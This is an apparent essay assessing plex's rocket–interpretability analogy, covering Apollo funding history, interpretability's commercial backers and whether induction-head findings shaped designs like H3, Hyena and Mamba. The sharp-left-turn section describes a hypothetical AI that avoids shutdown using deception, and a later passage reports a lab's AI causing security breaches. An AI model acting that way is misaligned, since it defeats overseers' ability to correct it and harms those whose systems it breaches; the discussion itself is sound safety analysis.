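# plex's rocket analogy and whether interpretability research speeds up AI capabilities

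## What does the post argue?

Interpretability research explains what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind ChatGPT and most other current AI systems. Many researchers took it up to make AI safer. In October 2024, a writer known as plex suggested on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in the dangers of AI, that it may make AI less safe. The post, *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (plex, 2024), compares interpretability researchers with the scientists of the Apollo programme, who worked to reach the moon with technology that also suited nuclear missiles. On this view, AI companies will use the researchers' findings to build stronger systems sooner.

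A neural network is a large set of simulated neurons, which are simple units that pass numbers to one another. Programmers run data through the network until it performs well, rather than writing out its behaviour themselves, which is why Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blog introduction to the subject, describes language models as "grown, not built". Nobody really knows how the finished network works, but anyone with access to the computer can see each neuron, each connection, and which neurons switch on when the model answers a question. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use this information to reverse engineer the network, by identifying the parts and steps that produce a behaviour. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require these explanations to be causal and falsifiable, meaning that it must be possible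 to show them to be wrong.

Interpretability research appeals to people concerned with safety because a researcher who found the circuit responsible for dishonesty might be able to redesign it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the case for it in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, complaining that nobody can yet catch a model red-handed. Anthropic is what plex calls a scaling lab, a company that trains the largest and most capable models.

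"Capabilities" refers both to what an AI system can do and to the research that makes it able to do more. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. A capabilities externality is an unintended increase in what models can do that results from safety research. Dual-use research is useful both for safety and for building stronger systems. Timelines are estimates of how long it will take to develop AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. Shorter timelines leave less time to solve alignment, so a safety researcher might regret having made a model more capable.

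plex is an independent, self-funded organiser of more than a dozen AI safety projects, among them the websites AISafety.com and AISafety.info. The post went up on 21 October 2024, and four days later a podcast of popular LessWrong posts carried a three-minute narration of it. It drew a discussion in the comments but was no sensation: it is not among the fifty highest-scoring posts of 2024 on LessWrong, which run from 612 points in readers' votes down to 267. The copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site for people who try to do good by calculation, had 14 points and one comment.

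### From the moon to the labs

The post has three short numbered parts and six footnotes, which contain much of the reasoning. It opens with the claim that the space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. This surprised plex until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. A footnote traces the space race back to the contest over nuclear missiles that followed the Second World War. Then plex wonders how much more enthusiastic the scientists were because they could say "I'm working towards a great scientific endeavor" rather than that they were working on the means to kill millions.

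The post makes two suggestions, one about why the government paid for rocket research and one about why scientists were happy to do it. The second doesn't require anyone to have lied, because a government that wants missiles can benefit from scientists' sincere wish to reach the moon.

In the second part, plex makes a parallel argument about AI. plex thinks alignment is "increasingly dominated by interpretability", together with what plex calls obedience, meaning techniques that get a model to do what its users ask. This also surprised plex, and a friend again offered an explanation, which was that a partial view into the black box is just the kind of technology scaling labs could use. Researchers who tell themselves that they are doing "pure alignment research to save the world" might be less keen if they saw themselves as toolmakers for the labs' next products. plex gives no figure for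 interpretability's share of the field and doesn't say who pays for it.

On obedience, the post relies on Andrew Critch, a mathematician who has worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Critch, quoted in the footnotes, objects to the common belief that obedience techniques slow the industry down. Critch argues that ChatGPT could never have reached 100 million users so fast if it had not been helpful. Companies might later profit without serving humans, in an economy of robots that produce and consume for one another, but Critch argues that for now the quickest way to grow is to make AI that does what people want.

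Critch's point is persuasive about obedience, but it needs further argument to apply to interpretability. Customers notice within a minute whether a chatbot follows instructions, and they pay for one that does, but hardly anyone buys a chatbot because somebody has explained its internals. If interpretability helps the labs, it must do so indirectly, and plex needs to explain how.

### How understanding would become capability

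According to plex, interpretability research can speed up capabilities in two ways, both of which start with researchers learning what some parts of a model do. In the first, engineers look at the internals and notice an inefficiency. The model may run a step it doesn't need, or compute something useful and then not use it. The engineers fix the problem, and the model can now use an ability it already had. Researchers call this kind of fix "unhobbling".

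The second route is through evaluation. A lab can most reliably test whether a change to its models is an advance by training a full-sized model, but that is very expensive. Tools that show what is going on inside a small model could help the lab see earlier which ideas are worth the money. The post's one technical example, a footnote about a model design called Hyena, is of this kind. In both routes, labs put the improvements into their next models, so models get stronger sooner and timelines shorten.

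*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* makes a related argument. Anyone who could see in detail how a language model computes its answers would find many coincidences and hacks that make it run. Seeing them would help a safety researcher judge whether the system should go any further. It would presumably also help an engineer who wanted better hacks, and the essay concludes that alignment and capabilities are probably intertwined.

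This chain is plausible, but any of its several steps could fail. An accurate explanation of a model may not suggest any way to improve it. If it does, engineers might have found the same improvement by trial and error a month later. The improvement may also be too small to affect timelines much.

The post suggests that researchers test themselves by asking, "Who will cite my work?" plex prefers this to asking whether they can imagine a story in which the work does good, since almost anyone can. It is a decent question because it directs attention to the actual users of a result, but it is a rough measure. Companies do not publish references with their products, and a citation in a capabilities paper may be only a courtesy. plex also grants in the same footnote that some interpretability and obedience work might reduce the risk, and leaves it to each researcher to find out whether theirs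 does.

Another of plex's complaints is that the field lacks research closure, the practice of keeping findings within a trusted group so that they don't speed up capabilities. Closure would help with work done at universities and charities, but it is hard to see how it could help inside a scaling lab, where the people plex wants to keep the findings from are the researchers' own colleagues.

### The advice

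In the third part, plex advises readers who want to prevent an AI catastrophe not to assume that the organisations around them point in the right direction. According to plex, companies have obvious reasons to steer idealistic people towards safety work that is dual-use, or even mainly good for capabilities. Many training programmes, plex adds, prepare their students for well-paid and prestigious jobs, and use those jobs as a flawed proxy for reducing the risk.

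In a footnote, plex offers a theory of how opinions spread. Humans copy those who visibly do well, and in alignment the people with money, confidence and a growing coalition work on interpretability and obedience. It is less attractive to imitate the older school, which holds roughly that the problem is hard, that nobody knows what they are doing, and that it will take a lot of careful philosophy and mathematics. plex therefore recommends spending enough time away from circles shaped by commercial pressure to form an "inside view", a judgement based on one's own understanding of the problem. Instead of "picking a job with safety in its title", plex then recommends back-chaining, which means imagining a world that has come through safely, asking what must have happened for it to do so, and reasoning back to something that you could do.

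In a 2025 comment that appears in *All of plex's Comments + Replies*, plex addressed a related question, guessing that Anthropic's existence had shortened timelines by zero to eight months. plex attributed the largest share of that effect, about 55%, to people who would otherwise have refused to work for a scaling lab or would have worked there less enthusiastically or effectively. The story of the Apollo scientists describes the same effect. However, plex's range includes zero, and the guess covers the whole company, of which interpretability is one part.

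### The sharp left turn

plex thinks interpretability cannot solve the alignment problem, a benefit that might have justified the research even if it speeds up AI capabilities. The reason is a danger that Nate Soares named the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares expects that at some point an AI system will begin to work well far outside its training conditions, well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering. He argues that its alignment will not extend to those new conditions.

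The argument rests on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, and the apes acquired hunger and sexual desire because these helped them do so. When their descendants became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms rather than adopting reproduction as their purpose. Soares imagines a company that trains its AI to accept being shut down, finds that the training works, and concludes that alignment is easy. Then the system's abilities increase sharply and it starts to avoid shutdown, using deception if that is useful. Soares's explanation is that many different kinds of training teach a system to think accurately, because that helps with almost any goal, but nothing pushes the goal itself as strongly towards what humans want.

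If this is right, methods that worked on weaker systems will all fail at about the same time, and plex counts interpretability among them. plex concedes that interpretability could plausibly help with systems that are slightly superhuman and roughly aligned, and that those systems might then "do our alignment homework" for much stronger ones. But plex thinks the effort going into interpretability is out of proportion to that hope, and sees no plans to switch to the very different style of research needed for the stronger systems.

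Alignment researchers disagree about whether a sharp left turn is coming. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* presents the case against it, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities, and attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems will have and how closely people will supervise them. Its author ends up mostly pessimistic. A less pessimistic reader has much less reason to accept plex's low estimate of what interpretability can do.

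### Three claims in one analogy

The comparison with rockets runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

The post's claim about motive is that interpretability has grown because it is useful to scaling labs, though plex never quite states this. The text goes from surprise at the field's growth to a friend's remark about usefulness, and readers have to infer the causal link. Good evidence would be budgets, hiring decisions or internal documents that show labs choosing interpretability for what it adds to their products. Without those, one could look for a funding pattern, such as money that arrives after a useful finding but does not go to equally promising safety work with no commercial use. If funders that sell no AI models favour interpretability as strongly as the labs do, commercial usefulness does not explain much of the growth.

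Whatever their reasons for funding interpretability research, labs may still use the results to build stronger models. To test this consequence claim, one would want to trace a particular finding to a change in how a lab designs or trains its models, and then to a measured gain. The gain must also be counterfactual, meaning that it would have come later, or never, without the interpretability work. To support the part about timelines, such gains must also be large or frequent.

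The claim that interpretability is not enough for the hardest part of alignment is the most difficult to test, because the decisive experiment would need a system capable of a sharp left turn. Researchers can get partial evidence by checking whether their tools keep working as models grow stronger, and whether those tools expose a model that is hiding its aims. Soares says a technical understanding of intelligence could weaken the prediction of a left turn, as could seeing AI systems pass important thresholds without a left turn. Interpretability might conceivably provide that understanding.

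plex's practical advice depends on these claims unequally. Suppose that the labs fund interpretability out of pure concern for safety. Its results could speed up capabilities all the same, and a worried researcher would still have a reason to work on something else. Suppose instead that the labs hoped for better products and got nothing. Then the motive was commercial and the harm is missing. Insufficiency alone shows only that the field needs other research as well.

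plex later came back to *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* with a self-review, which appears among the reviews of 2024 posts on LessWrong. It calls the post an experiment in making one point cleanly, and a successful one. plex mostly stands by "the main claim", which the review gives as two: that interpretability is insufficient for saving the world, and that it has strong potential to boost capabilities. On the debit side, plex credits the commenters with other explanations of why interpretability dominates, such as its value as training for ordinary machine-learning jobs. The summary leaves out the motive claim altogether, although the rockets were there mainly to illustrate it. The consequence claim has softened too. In 2024 plex wrote of tools that the labs "will repurpose", and "strong potential" promises rather less.

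## Does the rocket history fit, and is interpretability funded for what it adds to capabilities?

The 4.4% figure that surprised plex is correct. It was NASA's share of federal spending in 1966, its peak year. It overstates the cost of the race to the moon because it covers the whole agency, including scientific satellites and aircraft research. According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, about three-fifths of space programme spending between 1960 and 1973 went to Apollo and related projects.

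On LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that less than half of Apollo's budget went on launch vehicles, and that NASA mostly adapted these from military designs. If so, Apollo was a strange way for a government to pursue missiles. plex replied that the budget would have been far smaller if spaceflight had not overlapped with national security. Both could be right, since Byrnes was talking about what Apollo contributed to weapons and plex about why the government paid for it.

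### Missiles first, then the moon

Byrnes is right about the money. Apollo's direct costs came to $20.6 billion, and The Planetary Society puts launch vehicles at $9.4 billion of that, or 46%. Including another $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead lowers the share to 36%. Spacecraft cost $8.1 billion, much of it for things a warhead doesn't need, such as keeping a three-man crew alive.

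The comparison between a moon landing and a missile strike partly fits, since both need a powerful rocket and accurate guidance. But a warhead falls through the atmosphere and doesn't have to survive the landing. The Lunar Module, which carried two astronauts to the surface, had to brake with its own engine to land gently because the Moon has no air to slow it down. It was the part of Apollo that took longest. According to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, no module fit to land was available until the summer of 1969, and more money would not have helped because the designers had basic technical problems to solve.

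Byrnes's point about military designs holds for the early rockets. According to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *Early US Launch Vehicles*, Alan Shepard and Gus Grissom, the first Americans in space, each flew on an adapted Army Redstone in 1961, and the other four Mercury astronauts each flew on an Atlas. The two-man Gemini capsules used the Titan II, another missile. Even the F-1, the engine that lifted the Saturn V off the ground, began as an Air Force project in 1955. But the Air Force handed it to NASA in 1958, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Rocket Engine Evolution*, and would be unlikely to have done so if it had needed the engine for missiles.

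The Saturn V had one specific purpose, sending people to the moon (NASA, 2023), and was not a missile. James Webb, who ran NASA, put its power at 85 times that of an Atlas, which could already carry a nuclear warhead to the Soviet Union. The Saturn V's upper stages burned liquid hydrogen, which had to be stored and pumped at about −423 degrees Fahrenheit. That made it a poor fuel for a weapon that must stand ready for months and launch within minutes.

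Spaceflight also helped military work somewhat, or at least there was hope that it would. McDonnell, which built the Gemini capsule, wanted to sell a version to the Air Force. The overlap in staff was clearer. McDonnell had hired engineers to design the Phantom, a Navy fighter, and as that work ran down it was keen to move them to Gemini at NASA's expense. Spending on spaceflight therefore helped keep a military contractor's staff together, although Webb was trying to limit the practice.

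### What Kennedy wanted

President Kennedy explained his reasons in private on 21 November 1962, when he met Webb and other officials to discuss whether Apollo needed about $400 million more that year. The *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, which Dwayne Day prepared from the tape, shows Kennedy pressing Webb to accept that the moon landing was NASA's top priority, and Webb resisting. Kennedy said that nobody would give space such a priority "except for the defense implications". His second reason was that the Soviet Union had made it "a test of the system". He added, "I'm not that interested in space", and said the only justification for spending so much so fast was the hope of overtaking the Soviets.

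plex could fairly quote the remark about defence. Kennedy did not explain it, however, and most of what he said about his reasons concerned prestige. He complained that the United States was ahead in science and was paying $125 million for a particle accelerator at Stanford, but that nobody knew anything about it.

To spend the extra money before Congress approved it, Kennedy would have had to declare it necessary for national security, and his budget director, David Bell, questioned whether he could. Bell was talking only about speeding Apollo up, not about the whole programme, but his doubt would be odd if everyone in the room had thought of Apollo as missile research.

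Ten days after announcing the moon goal in 1961, Kennedy discussed a joint mission with Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, and he proposed a joint programme again at the United Nations in September 1963. He probably would not have invited the Soviets to take part if his real aim had been better missiles. NASA concludes that Apollo was a political decision, intended to demonstrate American power and the superiority of democratic capitalism.

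In another recording, from September 1963, Kennedy feared that the space programme had "lost its glamour", and according to AP he and Webb discussed winning the public back by stressing the programme's technological benefits and military uses. This is the reverse of plex's version, in which the moon was the attractive story about a military project.

Whether the budget would have been far smaller without the security overlap depends on what "security" means. If it includes the contest for prestige, plex is right, and plex mentions the symbolic value of showing a technological advantage in a footnote. If it means missile technology, the budgets fit the claim badly. NASA's budget rose from $964 million in 1961 to $5.1 billion in 1964, according to the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. The Defense Department had a separate space programme, which only doubled over the same years,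 from $814 million to $1.6 billion. Between 1966 and 1969, NASA's budget fell by 23% while the Defense Department's space spending rose by 19%. The military was paying for the space technology it wanted from its own budget, and it kept doing so as enthusiasm for the moon cooled. NASA has averaged 0.71% of federal spending since the 1970s, according to The Planetary Society.

Jackson Wagner extends the argument from missiles to satellites in a comment that also appears under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*. Spy satellites let each superpower count the other's missile silos, early-warning satellites watched for launches, and the Air Force designed GPS to guide precision weapons. Wagner concedes that the crewed part of Apollo, with its spacesuits and life support, turned out to be pretty useless to the military, but argues that this wasn't clear at the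 time. The Air Force had hoped to put soldiers in orbit, and the Soviets fitted a gun to a space station.

Wagner's argument supports plex's point about motive, because that point depends on what the funders expected. It gives less support to the claim that NASA's work strengthened the military. The Air Force designed GPS itself, and the Defense Department had a large space budget for developing such systems.

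The analogy still works as an example of mixed motives. A government paid for Apollo to beat a rival, while many of the scientists had other aims. Webb warned Kennedy that the people who would do "the real brainwork" doubted that a landing should come first, since they wanted to understand the space environment, and that calling it the top priority would lose the programme support. Webb defended the nobler purpose partly because it kept scientists on his side, which is close to what plex imagined. But the technology passed mostly from weapons to spaceflight. Plex's argument about AI requires it to pass the other way, from the idealists' research to the labs' products, and Apollo offers little precedent for that.

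### Why the field grew

Commenters offered several other explanations for interpretability's popularity. Leo Gao (leogao), who denies that interpretability has made any major contribution to capabilities, pointed to tractable projects with quick feedback. Jozdien thought the field offered clean, accessible problems. Oliver Habryka (habryka), who runs LessWrong, stressed hiring pipelines into the labs and career capital, meaning skills and a reputation that help people get jobs. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, disputed this and suggested public relations and regulation instead. plex replied that one of these could be the main cause, which is a large concession on motive.

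Some of these explanations are about researchers and others are about their funders, so several can be true at once. A student may choose interpretability because an experiment takes a week, while the lab that later hires the student wants something else. Quick feedback and clean problems don't rule out plex's suspicion, but they make it less necessary for explaining the field's growth, because a field that is easy to enter can grow without anyone steering people towards it.

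Amodei's essay arguing for interpretability, which is partly a recruiting pitch, gives Jozdien some support. Amodei tells academics that interpretability feels like basic science and that much of it doesn't need huge computing resources. A professor who can't afford to train a large model can still study how a small one works. He also tells neuroscientists that it's easier to collect data from artificial networks than from brains.

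Habryka's explanation is closer to plex's than it looks. If the labs hire people trained in interpretability for other work, the research strengthens the labs even if no engineer uses its findings. But any safety research that trains people in machine learning would do the same. People also leave the labs. Tom McGrath, for example, led a research team at Google DeepMind before co-founding Goodfire, an interpretability company.

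Amodei favours a law that would make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. A lab with a strong interpretability team would look good under such a law, so it would benefit from the research without making its models more capable.

### What buyers want from interpretability

In April 2025 Amodei stated a commercial motive for interpretability. He said Anthropic would try to use it to create "a unique advantage", especially in industries that highly value explanations of decisions. One of his examples is mortgage lending. Where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, they cannot use a model that nobody understands.

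This motive has little to do with stronger models. A lender that can explain why it refused a loan has a more useful model, but the model is no better at mathematics or writing code. Selling such a model might still speed up capabilities indirectly, because a lab can spend the revenue on training its next one. Critch makes the same argument about helpful chatbots, and it applies to anything a lab sells. The two routes that plex describes instead require a finding that engineers can use in building models.

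Amodei's remark also challenges Anthropic's competitors to invest more in interpretability if they don't like the prospect. Amodei is using the prospect of profit to promote research whose main justification in the essay is safety, much as Kennedy and Webb thought of using military benefits to promote the moon program. By Amodei's account, interpretability was central to Anthropic from the start, and the company's work on language models dates from 2021. Four years later, Amodei still saw a gap between theory and practical value. This is some evidence that products weren't Anthropic's main reason for funding interpretability, though a company can fund research for years in the hope of profit, and a chief executive is hardly a neutral witness.

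Goodfire's funding is better evidence that investors expect to make money from the field. The company raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The investment firm B Capital led the round, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, took part. Anthropic had joined an earlier $50 million round, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*.

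Goodfire offers customers help with designing and monitoring their models, as well as scientific discoveries from existing models. It found a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs, for Alzheimer's disease by examining a biological model built by the company Prima Mente. A hospital or drug company might pay a great deal for such a finding, even though it wouldn't make a chatbot more capable.

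Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the company's deals start in the seven figures and its customers work in areas such as life sciences, finance and government. He added that much of the work of adapting models still relied on traditional training techniques, so even Goodfire's revenue is an imperfect measure of what interpretability is worth. In the same interview, McGrath advised against using the company's new interpretability-based training methods on frontier (the most advanced) models for now.

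This money also can't explain how interpretability came to dominate alignment by October 2024, if it did, because Goodfire was only a few months old when plex wrote the post.

The funding round did, however, start an argument about where the technology would end up. The LessWrong user themanxloiner asked whether the round was a big deal, and in the discussion Habryka asked McGrath whether leading AI companies would be among Goodfire's main customers. McGrath thought it highly unlikely and called them "terrible customers". He argued that any one of them would want exclusive use of a technique, so Goodfire would in effect have a single buyer and need an enormous deal. A lab asked to pay that much would have every reason to do the work itself, since it already has most of the expertise. He added that Goodfire could hardly demonstrate a technique that changed how the lab trained its models without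 revealing how it worked.

Habryka welcomed the answer but expected the labs to get the technology by buying the company instead. Selling out to a frontier lab had worked well for other machine-learning startups. Habryka also wondered how else the investors expected to profit, since all the money seemed to be in training frontier models.

McGrath's reassurance had limits, because Goodfire might want to sell the labs monitoring tools and perhaps techniques that were good for alignment but also brought a small, bounded gain in capabilities, such as reducing hallucinations (false statements that models make with confidence). Participants in themanxloiner's thread disagreed about how much such training mattered to the business. McGrath endorsed a commenter's view that it was one of several directions and not crucial to profits, while a critic had heard from people who had worked with Goodfire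 that it was crucial to the company's sales pitches.

Habryka's guess looked better by November 2026, when The Information published *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. OpenAI was considering a price more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. The talks also covered a possible partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. McGrath may still have been right about the labs as customers, since a lab that would rather own a technique than rent it would naturally try to buy the company.

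OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. A lab can want that knowledge for safety, or because few customers will pay for a model that breaks into other people's computers. Neither reason requires the model to become more capable, but a lab that owned Goodfire could use the same tools when training its next model.

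## Has interpretability made AI systems more capable?

On plex's thread, Leo Gao claimed that nobody had used interpretability to make a major counterfactual contribution to capabilities. His claim allows for small improvements, and for large ones that engineers were about to find anyway. Oliver Habryka replied that the work of Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who did much to start mechanistic interpretability, had influenced the thinking of many researchers. Gao answered that such diffuse benefits are hard to attribute, and that work of this kind usually gets too little funding. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, disputed this.

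Gao and Habryka were talking about different kinds of influence, which need different evidence. If an engineer changes a design because of a finding, the influence can be traced through a paper that mentions the finding, a comparison of models with and without the change, or perhaps a released model that uses it. Reading Olah might instead help a researcher think more clearly, which wouldn't produce records like these. To detect that effect, one would have to ask engineers where their ideas came from, or compare teams that know the interpretability literature with teams that don't.

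A company that pays for an idea everyone can use keeps little of the benefit, so influencing the whole field would be an odd reason for a lab to hire interpretability researchers. Hiring them for their influence would make more sense if they mostly influenced colleagues at the same lab.

### Induction heads and hungry hippos

The best-documented case involves attention, the central component of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. A Transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and attention lets it compare each token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, so long texts require a lot of computation. Many attention heads split this work and learn to detect different patterns.

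An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely to come next. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head attends to tokens whose record matches the current token. Here the current token is "cat" and "sat" carries the record "cat", so the head copies "sat".

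*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage, Olah and colleagues at Anthropic, argued that induction heads might account for most of a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. In 34 Transformers, they found that induction heads formed early in training, just as this ability improved sharply. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced the ability, but for large models the researchers had only correlational evidence. They said they did the work for safety, because someone who understands the structures that produce a model's outputs may be able to anticipate problems in stronger models.

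Nine months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), a mostly Stanford group, used the idea in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to look for an alternative to attention that needed less compute. They started from state space models, which keep a running memory of fixed size instead of comparing every pair of tokens. The compute these models need grows much more slowly with the length of the text than attention's does. In practice, they still ran slower than Transformers because they used the hardware poorly, and they were worse at predicting text. The group set out to fix both problems, and began by looking for what the models couldn't do.

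They tested models on two toy tasks. In the first, named after the induction head, a special marker appeared twice in a string of 30 tokens, and the model had to give the token that had followed the marker the first time. In the second, associative recall, the model saw pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3", then a letter, and had to give the number paired with that letter. Attention scored 100% on both. Gated State Spaces, an existing state space design for language, scored 6.8% on the first task, where guessing gives 5%, and 78% on the second.

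The group's new layer, H3, adds what was missing by using two memories and two multiplications. The first memory holds the last few tokens. H3 multiplies this memory's output by the current token's value, which stores the value in the second memory if the right key came just before it. For example, "3" is stored when it follows "b". The second memory keeps the value for the rest of the text, and another multiplication outputs it when the key appears again. H3 scored 100% and 99.8%.

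H3 also predicted ordinary text better than Gated State Spaces. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the same uncertainty, so lower is better. At 125 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), H3 reached 21.0, compared with 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 20.6 for a Transformer. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers scored lowest, at 19.6.

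This looks like a capability gain from an interpretability finding, but another result from the same experiment weakens that case. Fu and colleagues also built a hybrid from two attention layers and Gated State Spaces, the layer that had failed the induction task. With a little attention to do the copying, it scored 19.8 and almost caught up. Solving the toy tasks mattered a good deal for a model without attention, but hardly at all for the hybrids that companies later built.

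Induction heads contributed even less to the speed results. At 1.3 billion parameters, the H3 hybrid generated up to 2.4 times as much text per second as a Transformer, because it keeps a running memory instead of looking back over the whole text at every step. State space models had this advantage before anyone tested them on induction. To speed up training, Fu and colleagues wrote an algorithm that used graphics chips more efficiently.

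### Hyena and the toy tests

Hyena, the design that plex cites, came two months after H3 from an overlapping group of researchers. It alternates multiplications with long convolutions, which are sums over earlier tokens, each weighted by how far back it lies. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) called their toy tasks "mechanistic interpretability benchmarks" and made them harder by using larger vocabularies and longer texts. They used the scores to choose between versions of the design. On texts of 131,000 tokens, Hyena got 97.2% of recall questions right, while H3 got 0.6%.

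The gains were smaller on real text. A 355-million-parameter Hyena came within 0.1 of a Transformer's perplexity with about 18% less training compute, which Poli and colleagues round to 20%. At the smallest size they tried, Hyena saved almost no compute. It ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000, but was slower on texts shorter than about 4,000 tokens.

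plex's interest was in the toy tests, as a cheap way to tell which designs deserve a full training run. Poli and colleagues offer some support: to their surprise, the ranking of designs on the toy tasks matched their ranking on a large collection of ordinary text. All of this was at fewer than a billion parameters, so it doesn't show that the tests can pick winners at the size of a commercial model.

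The tests also differ from the tools plex describes, which show what is going on inside a small model. An associative recall test is scored by the share of correct answers, so it can be run without looking inside the model. Interpretability gave the designers a reason to think that this test mattered.

Gao doubted that papers like these amounted to much, and later work partly supports him. H3 and Hyena passed the recall task in the H3 paper, but the task was too easy because it involves recalling one value at a time, while real text often requires many. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) proves that, on a harder version with many queries, designs with fixed convolutions need more layers as the vocabulary grows, while attention needs only a constant number.

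### The descendants in 2026

Neither design appears by name in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Sebastian Raschka's tally of the architectures of 101 language models with downloadable weights, but designs that share some of their ancestry do. The tally lists 15 models with DeltaNet-type layers and seven with layers such as Mamba's. Only one of the 101 has no attention at all, so hybrids have spread, but the hope of doing without attention remains largely unfulfilled.

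In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) built their model's basic block by combining H3's with a standard part of the Transformer. Mamba's main innovation is to let the current token determine what enters the running memory and what fades from it, and they name induction heads as one of two toy tasks that motivated this change. At three billion parameters, Mamba matched Transformers twice its size, and it generated text five times as fast as Transformers of similar size.

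The next step was to make the memory more selective. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, started from the fact that Mamba's successor, Mamba2, fades everything in memory at the same rate. An older design, DeltaNet, replaces only the value stored under the current key, but can't clear out a whole topic when the text moves on. Their Gated DeltaNet does both:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

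S is the memory, k and v are the current token's key and value, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves the memory unchanged. α sets how much of the old memory is kept, and β sets how far the new value overwrites whatever was stored under the same key. On tests that required finding facts in real documents, Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6%, slightly above Mamba2 but well below a Transformer's 37.0%. Hybrids that added attention over nearby tokens reached 39% and 40%.

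Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, then refined the gate. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 48-billion-parameter hybrid and a full-attention model in the same way, and the hybrid did better on every task they tried. It needed up to 75% less memory to store earlier text and generated up to six times as fast when working with a million tokens.

In July 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* calls essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. Of its 93 layers, 69 use the new component, and K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps all 69. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, describes K3 as the open frontier model in its article *Kimi K3* (2026). K3 is far larger than the 125-million-parameter experiment, and it shows that it was too early in 2023 to dismiss H3 as an architecture that would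 never reach a serious model.

The dates suggest that these models mostly did not need interpretability. Fu and colleagues credit the associative recall task to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others. The delta rule goes back to 1960, forget gates were in use by 2000, and DeltaNet appeared in 2021, a year before the main paper on induction heads. According to Yang and colleagues, DeltaNet got little attention because it was slow to train, until an efficient algorithm arrived in 2024. Slow hardware code held the design back, and knowledge of induction heads doesn't help make that code faster.

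The short convolution, a small part that mixes each token with the few before it, is a better candidate for a lasting contribution. H3's first memory and the first head in the induction circuit both do this job, and *Test-time regression* (2025) compares the two. Gated DeltaNet applies short convolutions to its queries, keys and values. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) reports that Mamba fails at associative recall without them.

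Still, short convolutions were ordinary components that any designer could have tried, and engineers adopted them before the 2025 work explained why they help. Knowing about induction heads may have led designers to them sooner, perhaps by months, but none of these papers measures how much longer it would have taken otherwise.

Habryka's point about diffuse influence gets some support here. Tri Dao is an author of the H3, Hyena and Mamba papers, and all three use induction or recall to explain what a good design must do. This is an example of interpretability shaping how researchers think, but the evidence covers only a small group of people. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the designs of their strongest models, so the effect at those companies could be larger or absent.

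### Attention sinks

Almost every model keeps some attention, so a finding that improved attention itself could matter more than a replacement for it. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) proposes a change to attention that lets induction heads form with fewer and narrower layers. The path from finding to design is very direct here, but the change isn't among the mechanisms in Raschka's count.

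Attention sinks are a more promising case. In standard attention, each head must distribute all of its weight over the tokens it can see, even if none of them is relevant. Many heads put most of it on the first token when it isn't useful elsewhere. A designer who knows this might want to give the head a way to do nothing, such as a gate, a number between zero and one that multiplies the head's output. When the gate is near zero, the head contributes almost nothing, wherever its weight went.

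Some current models use gated attention. In Kimi K3, the 24 layers that don't use the Kimi Linear component use it, and Raschka reports that K3.1 Pro replaced those layers with a different kind that is also gated. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* also lists a gated output in Olala v1.0 Mini, a small model from November 2026.

Whether this counts as a success for interpretability depends partly on how the field is defined. Anyone who trains Transformers can plot where the attention heads put their weight, and many engineers do so without considering themselves interpretability researchers. Explaining why the weight goes to a useless token is interpretability in the sense used here, because it accounts for what happens inside the network. A narrower definition that required reverse engineering a whole circuit would exclude it.

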